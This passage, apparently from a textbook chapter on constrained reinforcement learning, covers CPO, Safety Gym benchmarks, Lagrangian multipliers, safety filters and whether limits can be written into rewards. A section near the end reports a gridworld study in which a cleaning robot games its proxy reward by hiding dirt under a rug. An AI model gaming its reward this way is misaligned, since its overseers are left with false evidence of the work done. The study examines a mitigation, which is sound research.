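Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Joshua Achiam and colleagues in 2017, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to feasible. It uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of similar policies, which it can do fairly accurately. Each update looks for the nearby policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within budget. If no nearby policy is within budget, the update reduces cost and ignores reward. CPO therefore calculates a new penalty at every update instead of carrying a running total from earlier rounds.

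Suppose one update may change the robot's corridor share by at most 0.1. Starting from 0.2, the robot moves to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then stops without exceeding its budget. This assumes that it knows its expected cost. If it estimates the cost from 100 deliveries, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03. A robot already using its full budget could easily measure 0.07 bumps per delivery, conclude that it was under budget and move to a share of 0.6.

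CPO's theoretical guarantee allows for small violations caused by the difference between nearby policies, but it doesn't cover estimation errors. Neural networks require further approximations in the update. These errors mattered in the first large comparison of the methods.

### What the benchmarks measure

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests. Simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes in every episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) compared five algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks. The cost limit was 25 units per episode of 1,000 steps, with one unit for each step that involved an unsafe event. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. The figures are averages over three training runs per task, expressed as a share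 of PPO's result.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above budget | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also most of the excess cost, contrary to the results in the paper that introduced it. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and suspect that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian methods achieved at most 5% of PPO's return. A robot that makes little progress can easily meet a cost budget, so a low cost means little unless the return is also known.

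Averages also hide the worst episodes. *Saute RL* reports costs during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals:

| Method | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 68 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 16.7 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 83 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 73 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 1.0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget added to the state | 0.2 | 0 |

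PID control lowered the mean cost but had the worst tail. The last method is designed for almost-sure safety but did not fully achieve it during training. At most 1% of its episodes had any cost, so with a mean of 0.22, those episodes averaged at least 22.

Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, keeps the budget of 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used it to compare a limit on average cost with a limit on expected excess, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - b)] \le 0$. The second limit counts only cost above the budget $b$, so low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones. The results below are for a simulated car driving to goals. The first three agents observe how much of their budget they have used.

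| Limit during training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Expected excess, varied budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |
| Expected excess, one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost, no memory of cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |

All four agents pass the benchmark's test, which is based only on mean cost. The agent in the first row passes even though it exceeds the budget in more than a third of its episodes. Among agents trained on varied budgets, the stricter limit cut the share of episodes over budget to 9% and reduced the return by only 2%. But some episodes still exceeded the budget, which the formula does not allow.

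Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that their main method, the one in the second row, beat every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks and matched or beat them on six tasks about speed. Part of the advantage may come from two other features of their work. Their network also predicts the full distribution of returns, and for each task they chose the best of four budgets after training, provided that mean cost stayed below 25. They defend choosing the budget this way by saying that users could adjust it in the same way.

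### Enforcing a limit outside the reward

None of these training methods guarantees that the next action is safe. Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits allowing no violation at any step are hard to learn, so engineers often enforce them with a filter outside the policy. Four common filters require different information about the environment.

| Filter | Model it needs | Guarantee if the model is right |
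|---|---|---|
| Action mask | A list of unsafe actions for each state | The agent never takes a listed action |
| Shield from temporal logic | A finite model of every move by the surroundings that affects safety | The agent never breaks the stated rule |
| Control barrier function | Equations for how actions change the state, with a bound on their error | An agent that starts in the safe set stays in it |
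| Backup policy | A prediction of the next action's result and of the backup's path afterwards | The agent can always still reach a safe stop |

An action mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the others before the policy chooses. Masking the corridor would give the robot no bumps and a reward of 6. The mask is easy to build because it depends only on the present action. For the same reason, if every permitted action in some state leads to an accident two steps later, the mask will not prevent it.

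A shield takes more future steps into account. Engineers write a rule, such as "after a bump, stay still until someone presses reset", in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. Software translates the rule into a small state machine, combines it with a model of the surroundings and treats the result as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst move for the agent. Solving the game identifies all the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of them. The model needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the surroundings can do. The number of states also grows very quickly as the model becomes more detailed.

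A control barrier function suits continuous movement. The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere, then requires that

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \kappa)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose a robot must stay half a metre from people, so $h$ is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5, and $\kappa = 0.25$. At 2.5 metres, the gap may shrink by at most 0.5 metres in one step, and at 1 metre by at most 0.125. If the person 1 metre away can walk 0.3 metres towards the robot in one step, the robot must back away by at least 0.175 metres. If a wall blocks it, the robot has no permitted action and the guarantee fails. A valid barrier function has to exclude such positions from the safe set in advance.

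With a backup policy, the engineer supplies a simple controller that can bring the agent to safety, for example by braking to a halt. Before each learned action, the filter checks whether the backup would still work afterwards. If not, it switches to the backup immediately. If the robot drives at 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and checks every half second, it needs 3 metres of free corridor to continue at full speed, because it will cover 1 metre before the next check and then need 2 more to stop.

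Each of these guarantees depends on the accuracy of its model and covers only what the agent controls. A person can still walk into a parked robot, so an achievable rule would be that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. If the reward doesn't account for the actions a filter blocks, the policy may not learn to avoid them and may take them once someone removes the filter.

### When no policy meets every limit

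Suppose the manager adds a second limit, an average delivery time of at most three minutes. The corridor takes two minutes and the detour six, so the average is $6 - 4p$ and the new limit requires $p \ge 0.75$. The bump budget requires $p \le 0.5$. Each limit is reasonable alone, but no policy can meet both, so the problem is infeasible.

The Lagrangian method does not announce this. It gives each limit its own multiplier, $\lambda_1$ for bumps and $\lambda_2$ for time, and raises whichever limit the robot currently breaks. But for every value of $p$,

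$$20\,(0.2p - 0.1) + (3 - 4p) = 1$$

If both multipliers have the learning rate $\alpha$, the quantity $20\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ therefore grows by at least $\alpha$ in every round, whatever the robot does. Multipliers that keep growing suggest that the limits conflict, but they can also grow for a long time when the limits can all be met and the learner is slow. If the limits do conflict, the manager has to relax one, decide which matters more or give the robot another option, such as a faster detour.

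A feasible limit can still cause problems if no policy can stay strictly below it. With a budget of zero bumps, the robot can never be under budget, so the multiplier can never fall. If the robot tries the corridor on 1% of trips to keep learning, the multiplier from the earlier example keeps rising by 0.2 every round. The limit on expected excess has the same problem, because excess cannot be negative. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore tolerate a small violation, which lets the multiplier fall again.

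They also trained an agent with separate budgets for three kinds of cost in a more crowded task. With all three budgets at zero, it earned a return of −0.33 and still incurred a cost of 4.3 per episode. With each budget at 15, it earned 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. The first result doesn't prove that zero cost was impossible, because the agent may have failed to learn a policy that achieves it. In a small problem with a known model, a linear program can determine whether a budget is feasible, since expected costs are linear in a policy's visit counts. In a larger problem, an engineer can train an agent to minimize cost alone. The budget is feasible if that agent meets it, but may still be feasible if the agent doesn't.

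## Whether a constraint can be written into the reward

The building manager could drop the delivery robot's budget for bumps and instead subtract a penalty from its reward for each bump. The problem would then have a single reward, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could work on it, with no multipliers to adjust.

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization of the expected value" of a cumulative reward. This suggests that a constraint can always be written into the reward. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) points out that the hypothesis may be advice to researchers to concentrate on problems with one objective, or it may be the claim that one reward function is enough for any problem. CMDPs contradict the claim unless they can be rewritten with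 a single reward.

### A price for each bump

If the manager subtracts $c$ points for each bump, the corridor is worth $10 - 0.2c$ and the detour 6, so they tie at $c = 20$, as they did with the multiplier.

| Coefficient $c$ | Value of corridor | Value of detour | Best choice | Expected bumps | Delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Corridor | 0.2 | 10 |
| 19 | 6.2 | 6 | Corridor | 0.2 | 10 |
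| 20 | 6 | 6 | Any mixture | 0 to 0.2 | 6 to 10 |
| 21 | 5.8 | 6 | Detour | 0 | 6 |
| 100 | −10 | 6 | Detour | 0 | 6 |

The best policy within the budget of 0.1 is to toss a coin, which earns 8 points per delivery. If the penalty is below 20, the robot breaks the budget on average, and if it is above 20, the robot needlessly gives up 2 points per delivery. At exactly 20, the coin toss is optimal, but so is every other policy, including always taking the corridor.

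The critical coefficient does not depend on the budget, so it would still be 20 if the manager changed the budget to 0.05 or 0.15. A penalty produces the right behaviour only if the budget is zero, when any coefficient above 20 works, or if the budget is above 0.2, when any coefficient below 20 works.

A more elaborate reward would not help. Any reward function gives the corridor some expected value $a$ and the detour some expected value $b$, so the coin toss is worth $(a + b)/2$, which cannot be higher than both.

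### The argument from randomized policies

The same reasoning applies to a large class of problems:

1. Every finite MDP with a discounted reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy.
2. In some CMDPs, all the optimal policies are randomized.
3. For those CMDPs, therefore, no reward function on the same states and actions has exactly the same optimal policies.

The robot example is enough to establish the second premise. Szepesvári uses an example with two states, which also shows that the best policy in a CMDP can depend on how often the agent starts in each state, whereas an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best wherever the agent starts.

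Suppose a quarter of the robot's parcels go to an annexe that it reaches through an empty yard, with no risk of bumps. These trips use none of the budget, so the robot may now take the corridor on two thirds of its other trips instead of half, even though nothing about those trips has changed. The robot cannot work out the right way to deliver a parcel from that parcel alone, because the answer depends on how much of the budget its other trips use.

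The conclusion does not cover CMDPs that have a deterministic optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. A designer could, for instance, give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But a designer who can write that reward already knows the policy and has little need of learning.

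The manager might also refuse to let the robot choose its route at random. Szepesvári concedes that randomness is hard to defend in practice, because people will ask who is accountable for the result and whether anyone can explain or reproduce it. If the robot must use one route for all deliveries, the detour is the best route within the budget, and a coefficient of 21 is enough to make the robot choose it.

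Even then, a fixed coefficient does not always work. Suppose a third route, through the lobby, earns 7 and causes 0.1 bumps, which makes it the best single route within the budget. The lobby beats the detour only if $7 - 0.1c$ is more than 6, so $c$ must be below 10. It beats the corridor only if $c$ is above 30, so no coefficient makes the lobby the best of the three routes.

If the lobby earned 8.5 instead, any coefficient between 15 and 25 would select it, and it would also beat the coin toss between corridor and detour. A penalty can therefore work well, but it can select an option on its own only if that option lies above every straight line between two others on a graph of reward against cost. The designer usually doesn't know in advance whether it does. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the search harder, because deciding whether any such policy meets all the limits is NP-hard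 in general.

### Knowing the best value without knowing the policy

A theorem about CMDPs seems to offer a way out. In 2019 Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, CMDPs have no duality gap. This means that the Lagrangian's highest value at the right multiplier equals the best feasible reward, as it does for the robot. It is tempting to conclude that the designer only needs to find that multiplier and then train on the combined reward. But at the robot's multiplier of 20, the Lagrangian has the same value for every corridor share $p$:

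$$6 + 4p - 20\,(0.2p - 0.1) = 8$$

A robot that always takes the corridor scores 10 and loses 2 for its excess bumps. A robot that always takes the detour scores 6 and gains 2 for its unused budget. Both end up with 8, the same as the coin-tossing robot. The multiplier gives the designer the value of the best policy but doesn't distinguish that policy from the others. Szepesvári calls the mistake the "scalarization fallacy".

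Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the penalty can fail completely in an ordinary task. An agent has a base and two sites to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

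A good policy is easy to find. If the agent chooses between its two permitted moves with equal probability at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place. Now suppose the designer gives 1 point for each step at the base and weights of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for steps at the sites:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can and spends half its time there.
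- If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent goes to that site and never leaves.
- If both weights are 1, the agent earns 1 point per step wherever it goes, so every policy is optimal.

The last case is the one with no duality gap. Subtracting the two required thirds from 1 leaves 1/3, the share of time the best policy spends at the base. But the combined reward is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about the task.

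Guards and cleaning robots have jobs like this. A deterministic policy without memory always leaves the base for the same site, so it cannot keep both sites covered. An agent that remembers its recent moves can do the job without randomness by repeating a fixed patrol: base, two steps at one site, base, two steps at the other.

### The practical case against fixed penalties

Even where a suitable coefficient exists, practitioners still have to find it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning practitioners should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They tested neural networks in general, not reinforcement learning, but the mathematics is closely related.

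They begin with a problem that has no randomness, which is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. Replacing the limit with a penalty $c \sin x$ added to the objective gives $x = \pi/2$ when $c$ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ when $c$ is above 1, which is far too cautious. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie, and every point between them is worse. The robot at $c = 20$ could at least happen to toss a coin, but here no value of $c$ makes $\pi/6$ optimal.

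In a more realistic test, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest produced averages of 54% or less, and the six largest produced 75% or more. With an adaptive multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the coefficient that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. In another test, which required at least half of a network's weights to be zero, such a search took seven full training runs.

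A coefficient sets a trade-off between reward and cost, but the manager cares about the level of cost. Ramirez and colleagues think that using a coefficient instead of a limit also weakens accountability. Anyone who reads the specification can object if the manager raises the budget from 0.1 bumps to 0.15. But if an engineer lowers the coefficient from 21 to 19, the change can look like routine tuning, although it raises the robot's expected bumps from 0 to 0.2. Without a stated limit, the manager also has nothing to compare the measured result with.

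Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no natural threshold, and that they are easy to use and often good enough. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge, and that a network that meets a requirement on its training data may violate it on new data, though they reply that penalties have the same problem with new data.

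They also exempt classical penalty methods, which charge only for the amount by which a solution exceeds the limit. For the robot, such a method would maximize

$$6 + 4p - K\max(0,\; 0.2p - 0.1)$$

With any $K$ above 20, the best choice is $p = 0.5$, the coin toss. This does not contradict the argument from randomized policies, because the charge depends on the average number of bumps across all deliveries and is not a reward for an action in a state. Nobody can observe that average after a single trip. If the manager applied the same formula to each trip separately, the charge would be $0.9K$ for a bump and zero otherwise, which is an ordinary fixed penalty.

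### Giving the agent a memory

The argument from randomized policies covers only rewards on the same states and actions, so a designer can try to get around it by adding information to the state. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the agent's accumulated cost. If this total exceeds the limit, a coefficient times the whole total is subtracted from the reward. They prove that an infinite coefficient gives the best policy that stays within the limit in every run. A large enough finite coefficient guarantees a policy that meets the limit on average, though not necessarily the best one.

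Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day and receives this penalty if it has more than one bump. Working backwards from the last delivery gives its best policy for each coefficient.

| Coefficient | Bumps per day | Reward per delivery | Average within one bump a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.15 | 8.30 | No |
| 14.3 | 0.997 | 7.99 | Yes |
| 14.5 or more | 0.893 | 7.79 | Yes |

At coefficients of 14.5 and above, the robot switches to the detour after its first bump, which is the same policy that met the almost-sure limit. At 14.3 it does almost as well as the coin-tossing robot, so memory makes a penalty much more useful. But only a narrow range of coefficients achieves this, and a designer would need to know the bump probability to find it. The guarantee doesn't help to find that range, because for this robot it requires a coefficient of about 206.

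With a penalty of 14.3 points per bump, the robot also meets the average limit in a strange way, by behaving recklessly on its worst days. If it bumps someone on its first delivery, it risks the corridor once more. If it then bumps a second person, it keeps using the corridor for the rest of the day, because each further bump adds only the same penalty.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the multiplier to the state, so the agent learns during training what to do at every value of the multiplier. After training, the multiplier keeps changing as the agent breaks or meets the constraint. With a step size of 10, each bump raises the multiplier by 9 and each delivery without a bump lowers it by 1, though never below zero. The trained robot takes the corridor when the multiplier is below 20 and the detour when it is above 20.

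This robot does not toss a coin. After a bump when the multiplier is near the threshold, it takes about nine detours, then returns to the corridor. In the long run it uses the corridor on nearly half its trips and earns nearly 8 per delivery. It also keeps closer to the budget than the coin-tossing robot does. It risks a bump only when the multiplier is at most 20, so the multiplier never exceeds 29. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot is therefore never more than 2.9 bumps over its running budget. That allows at most 102 bumps in 1,000 deliveries. The coin-tossing robot exceeds that number in 39% of runs of the same length.

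Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If some policy stays strictly within every limit, the agent's long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 long runs.

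The reward in this method is a single number, which gives some support to the reward hypothesis. But the budget of 0.1 is in the rule that updates the multiplier, not in the reward. If an engineer removed that rule, the trained robot would go back to one route for every delivery.

An action mask is a simpler way to enforce an absolute prohibition, and an ordinary reward is then enough for the remaining actions. But a mask can only forbid actions outright, so it can't express a limit on an average, such as at most 0.1.

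### Rewards that change during training

Another reply is to keep the original states and actions but let the reward change. CMDPs belong to a larger class called convex MDPs, in which the goal is to minimize a convex function of the policy's visit counts. Other goals in this class include imitating an expert's pattern of visits and visiting all states as evenly as possible to gather data. A fixed reward cannot express every such goal, but a designer can treat each one as a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximize the current reward and the other changes the reward in response.

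Suppose the manager wants the robot to use both routes equally often. In each round, the reward player assigns a higher reward to whichever route the robot has used less, and the robot switches to it. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. No single round's reward expresses the goal, but the average of the robot's policies approaches an even split.

Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why the last round is not enough. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins as often as she loses whatever she does, so always playing rock is a best response. But it is a bad strategy, because Bob can switch to paper. Similarly, many policies are best responses to the right multiplier, but some of them would make the multiplier change.

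He therefore concedes that methods for single rewards remain useful inside a loop that adjusts the multiplier, but he thinks most researchers wrongly make the multiplier change more slowly than the policy. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between its extremes under that arrangement, but settled on the right mixture when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. He had not seen a complete proof that the faster version works in general.

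Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that if only one policy maximizes the combined reward at the right multiplier, training approaches that policy. Otherwise the designer cannot stop training at an arbitrary moment and keep the current policy. Averaging the policies from all rounds would solve this, but it is awkward with neural networks because averaging their weights does not average their behaviour.

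### Which preferences a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They consider preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They also let the discount depend on what happens at each step. Under their reading of the hypothesis, a reward can express the preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

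- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
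- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. They are enough to assign a number to each whole history, but a reward based on that number might depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone.

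The manager's preferences violate independence. The manager prefers always taking the detour to always taking the corridor, because the corridor breaks the budget. Mixing each option half and half with the detour reverses that preference. The first mixture is still the detour, which earns 6, but the second is the coin toss, which earns 8 within the budget. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same reversal in a small CMDP with four possible histories.

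Continuity fails too, because the detour ranks between the coin toss and the corridor, yet no mixture of those two is exactly as good as the detour. The coin toss alone is better, but any mixture that includes the corridor, however small its share, exceeds the budget and is worse.

If the manager minds a second bump in a day more than the first, the value of a step depends on earlier steps, and the fifth axiom fails. Adding the number of bumps so far that day to the state can fix this. Adding memory does not fix the violation caused by an average budget, because whether one delivery is acceptable then depends on what the robot might have done on others.

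Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion by defining a task as a ranking of all policies. They use this definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly. They prove that a single reward can express a task that combines several rewards only when the combination is a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't express the task of maximizing one reward subject to a threshold on another, unless the constraint makes no real difference. This is because expected return is linear, which is also why unhackable proxies are so rare.

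Skalse and Abate identify other tasks that an ordinary reward cannot express. For example, an investor may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward on states and actions can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utilities of the original return across all possible histories.

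An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" is difficult for another reason. It concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a known building, a designer could list every place from which a robot can return and penalize it for entering any other, but the list would be wrong in a different building.

### When harms do trade off

A defender of the reward hypothesis can argue that the fault in the independence example lies with the manager's preferences. If sending the robot through the corridor is unacceptable, it is odd to approve a coin toss that sends it there half the time. On this view, the manager should decide how bad a bump is and subtract that many points for each one. With a penalty of 15 points per bump, the corridor is worth 7, the coin toss 6.5 and the detour 6. With a penalty of 30, they are worth 4, 5 and 6. No penalty makes the coin toss the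 single best choice, so a manager who knows the right penalty has no reason to toss a coin.

This objection is right for many costs. Energy use, wear on the wheels and a slightly bumpy ride have no natural limit, and under a budget for them, a tiny excess would count as a failure while any saving below the budget would count for nothing. But a manager often has a limit on a cost without having a weight for it in the reward. The limit may come from a law or an insurance contract, and the manager may have no authority to accept more injuries to other people in return for faster deliveries.

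A fixed penalty that keeps bumps within a limit may stop doing so when conditions change. Suppose the manager deducts 21 points per bump, so the robot always takes the detour. Better lighting then reduces the chance of a bump in the corridor from 0.2 to 0.16. A trip through the corridor is now worth $10 - 0.16 \times 21 = 6.64$ points, more than the detour, so the robot uses the corridor for every delivery. The expected number of bumps per delivery rises from 0 to 0.16, even though the corridor is safer. This is an improvement if a bump really is as bad as losing 21 points, but if the manager has promised no more than 0.1 bumps per delivery, it breaks that promise, and the robot should take the corridor on only 62.5% of its trips.

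## When the constraint itself is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the manager's limit of 0.1 bumps per delivery is correct. Someone has to decide which events count, how to detect them and how many to allow, and a mistake in any of these decisions gives the robot the wrong limit. Even a correct limit helps only if something enforces it.

### Four errors

The delivery robot example can show each error separately. In the first three rows of the table, the robot follows the best policy that appears to stay within its budget.

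| Error | Example | Corridor share | Bumps recorded per delivery | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard left out | On 30% of detours, the robot waits for a lift in front of a fire door | 50% | 0.10 | It blocks the fire door on 15% of deliveries |
| Cost measured badly | The sensor misses half of all bumps | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 bumps per delivery |
| Wrong budget | The insurer allows 0.1 bumps a day, and the robot makes ten deliveries a day | 50% | 0.10 | One bump a day, ten times the limit |
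| Limit not enforced | An engineer stops the earlier Lagrangian training at round 11 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 bumps per delivery |

Only the enforcement error shows up in the bump records. In the other three cases, the robot appears to use exactly its budget.

A limit on one hazard can also make another worse. If the manager cuts the bump budget to zero, the robot takes the detour every time and blocks the fire door on 30% of deliveries instead of 15%. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes omitted hazards from underestimated costs in systems that plan by predicting what their actions will do. Better predictions can correct an underestimated cost, but they don't help with a hazard that is missing from the criteria for judging plans.

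Standard benchmarks come with a short list of hazards. *CRAX* (2026) offers five types of cost, which penalize collisions or entering hazard regions, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb, and leaving the permitted area. A robot parked in front of a fire door incurs none of these costs unless a designer has marked that spot as a hazard.

Researchers also disagree about budgets. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that where safety means never entering an unsafe state, any budget above zero encodes "an arbitrary notion of 'acceptable risk'" and confuses the goal with a training setting. This is a fair criticism of benchmarks, where researchers often choose budgets to make a task neither too easy nor too hard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried a single budget of 20 on six tasks. On two of them, every method's return fell to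 near zero, even for a method with access to the true cost. The criticism is weaker when someone outside the training process, such as an insurer, sets the budget. A budget of zero may also be impossible to meet.

### What a stated limit makes easier

Anyone can test a limit of 0.1 bumps per delivery by counting bumps, whereas an expected return of 8 means little to someone who doesn't know how the designer scored deliveries. Over 1,000 deliveries, a robot that just meets the limit will bump about 100 people and will very rarely reach 130, so a count near 160 leaves little doubt that the robot is breaking the limit. An observer can also check the sensor by watching 100 corridor trips. If the sensor misses half the bumps, the observer will see about 20 and the sensor will record about 10. The manager can find the budget error by reading the insurance contract.

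No such check exists for a hazard that the constraint leaves out, so in this respect a constraint is no easier to write than a reward. Counting bumps more carefully will never reveal a blocked fire door, so someone has to think of fire doors or happen to notice a blocked one.

Checks made before deployment can also go out of date. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends monitoring a deployed agent for unusual behaviour and giving it a cautious fallback, because constrained training cannot prepare it for every disturbance.

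### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Singha points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward. But a constraint can stop a reward hack if its cost counts that hack. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example in which the cost counts the hack exactly.

A robot moves around a grid of five by five cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can pick up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover a patch with a rug. Three signals describe what it does:

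- The proxy reward is the number of cells that a cheap sensor reads as clean. Covered dirt counts as clean.
- The true reward is the number of patches that reach the bin.
- The cost is the number of patches the robot covers, plus one if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends.

Each patch can end up in one of four ways.

| What happens to the patch | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
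|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up but never reaches the bin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the gain in proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the patches gives the same identity for a whole episode:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

If something outside the policy always kept the cost at or below $K$, the true reward in every episode would be at least the proxy gain minus $K$. Osei proves this but does not test such a cap. The guarantee also depends on the proxy gain, so a robot that does nothing satisfies it with a true reward of zero.

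The experiment used a fixed penalty instead, with no budget or adjustable multiplier. Osei trained one agent on the proxy gain alone and another on the proxy gain minus twice the cost. Both agents also received potential-based bonuses to guide them towards the dirt.

| Final run | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cells the sensor reads as clean | 23 | 23 |
| Patches taken to the bin | 0 | 2 |
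| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy gain | 2 | 3 |
| Cost | 2 | 1 |

The penalty stopped the robot from covering dirt, and the robot delivered two of the four patches. But a cost of 1 without any covering means the robot ended the episode still carrying a patch, although Osei describes the final policy as free of this behaviour. The sensor scores don't quite fit either, because the grid starts with 20 cells that read as clean, so a proxy gain of 2 should give 22, not 23.

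The penalty may also explain less of the difference between the two agents than it appears to, because the second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recorded runs of an honest policy. In an earlier version, training gradually overwrote those recordings, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent.

The penalty in effect corrected the proxy reward, although Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward. By the identity, the proxy gain minus the cost is the true reward, so a penalty weight of 1 would have given the agent the true return over an undiscounted episode, apart from the bonuses. Osei used a weight of 2, which trained the agent on the true reward minus the cost.

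This was possible because Osei wrote the cost after identifying both exploits. If the robot could also push dirt into a corner that the sensor doesn't cover, the proxy would rise without any change in the true reward or the cost, and the identity would fail. The result, which comes from one small preprint with a single grid layout, shows that a cost can prevent a known exploit, but it doesn't help a designer find unknown ones.

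### Constraints as a description of behaviour

Designers can also use constraints from the start to describe the behaviour they want. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) does this for video game characters. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

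They first tried to get this behaviour with fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every weight produced a policy that met it, and many of these policies also performed well. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 combinations of weights produced a policy that performed well and met both requirements. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced a policy that performed well and met them all.

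Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits on how often each event could occur. Each cost is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time the event occurs. A designer can write "at most 1% of the time on lava" without knowing how to weigh lava against reaching the goal, and the training algorithm adjusts the multipliers.

The character learned to meet each of five requirements when trained on one at a time. When trained on all five together, it met them but failed to reach the goal. The researchers solved this by adding another constraint, that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes. This made part of the task a constraint, because otherwise the character could satisfy its limits by doing very little.

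These limits are easy to check, but the designer still has to choose the right events to limit. Requiring a character to keep a marker in view can make it look attentive, or can make it walk sideways while staring at a post. Roy and colleagues, unlike Osei, did not write their costs in response to a particular exploit, but they still had to know in advance what behavior they wanted.

### Learning limits from examples

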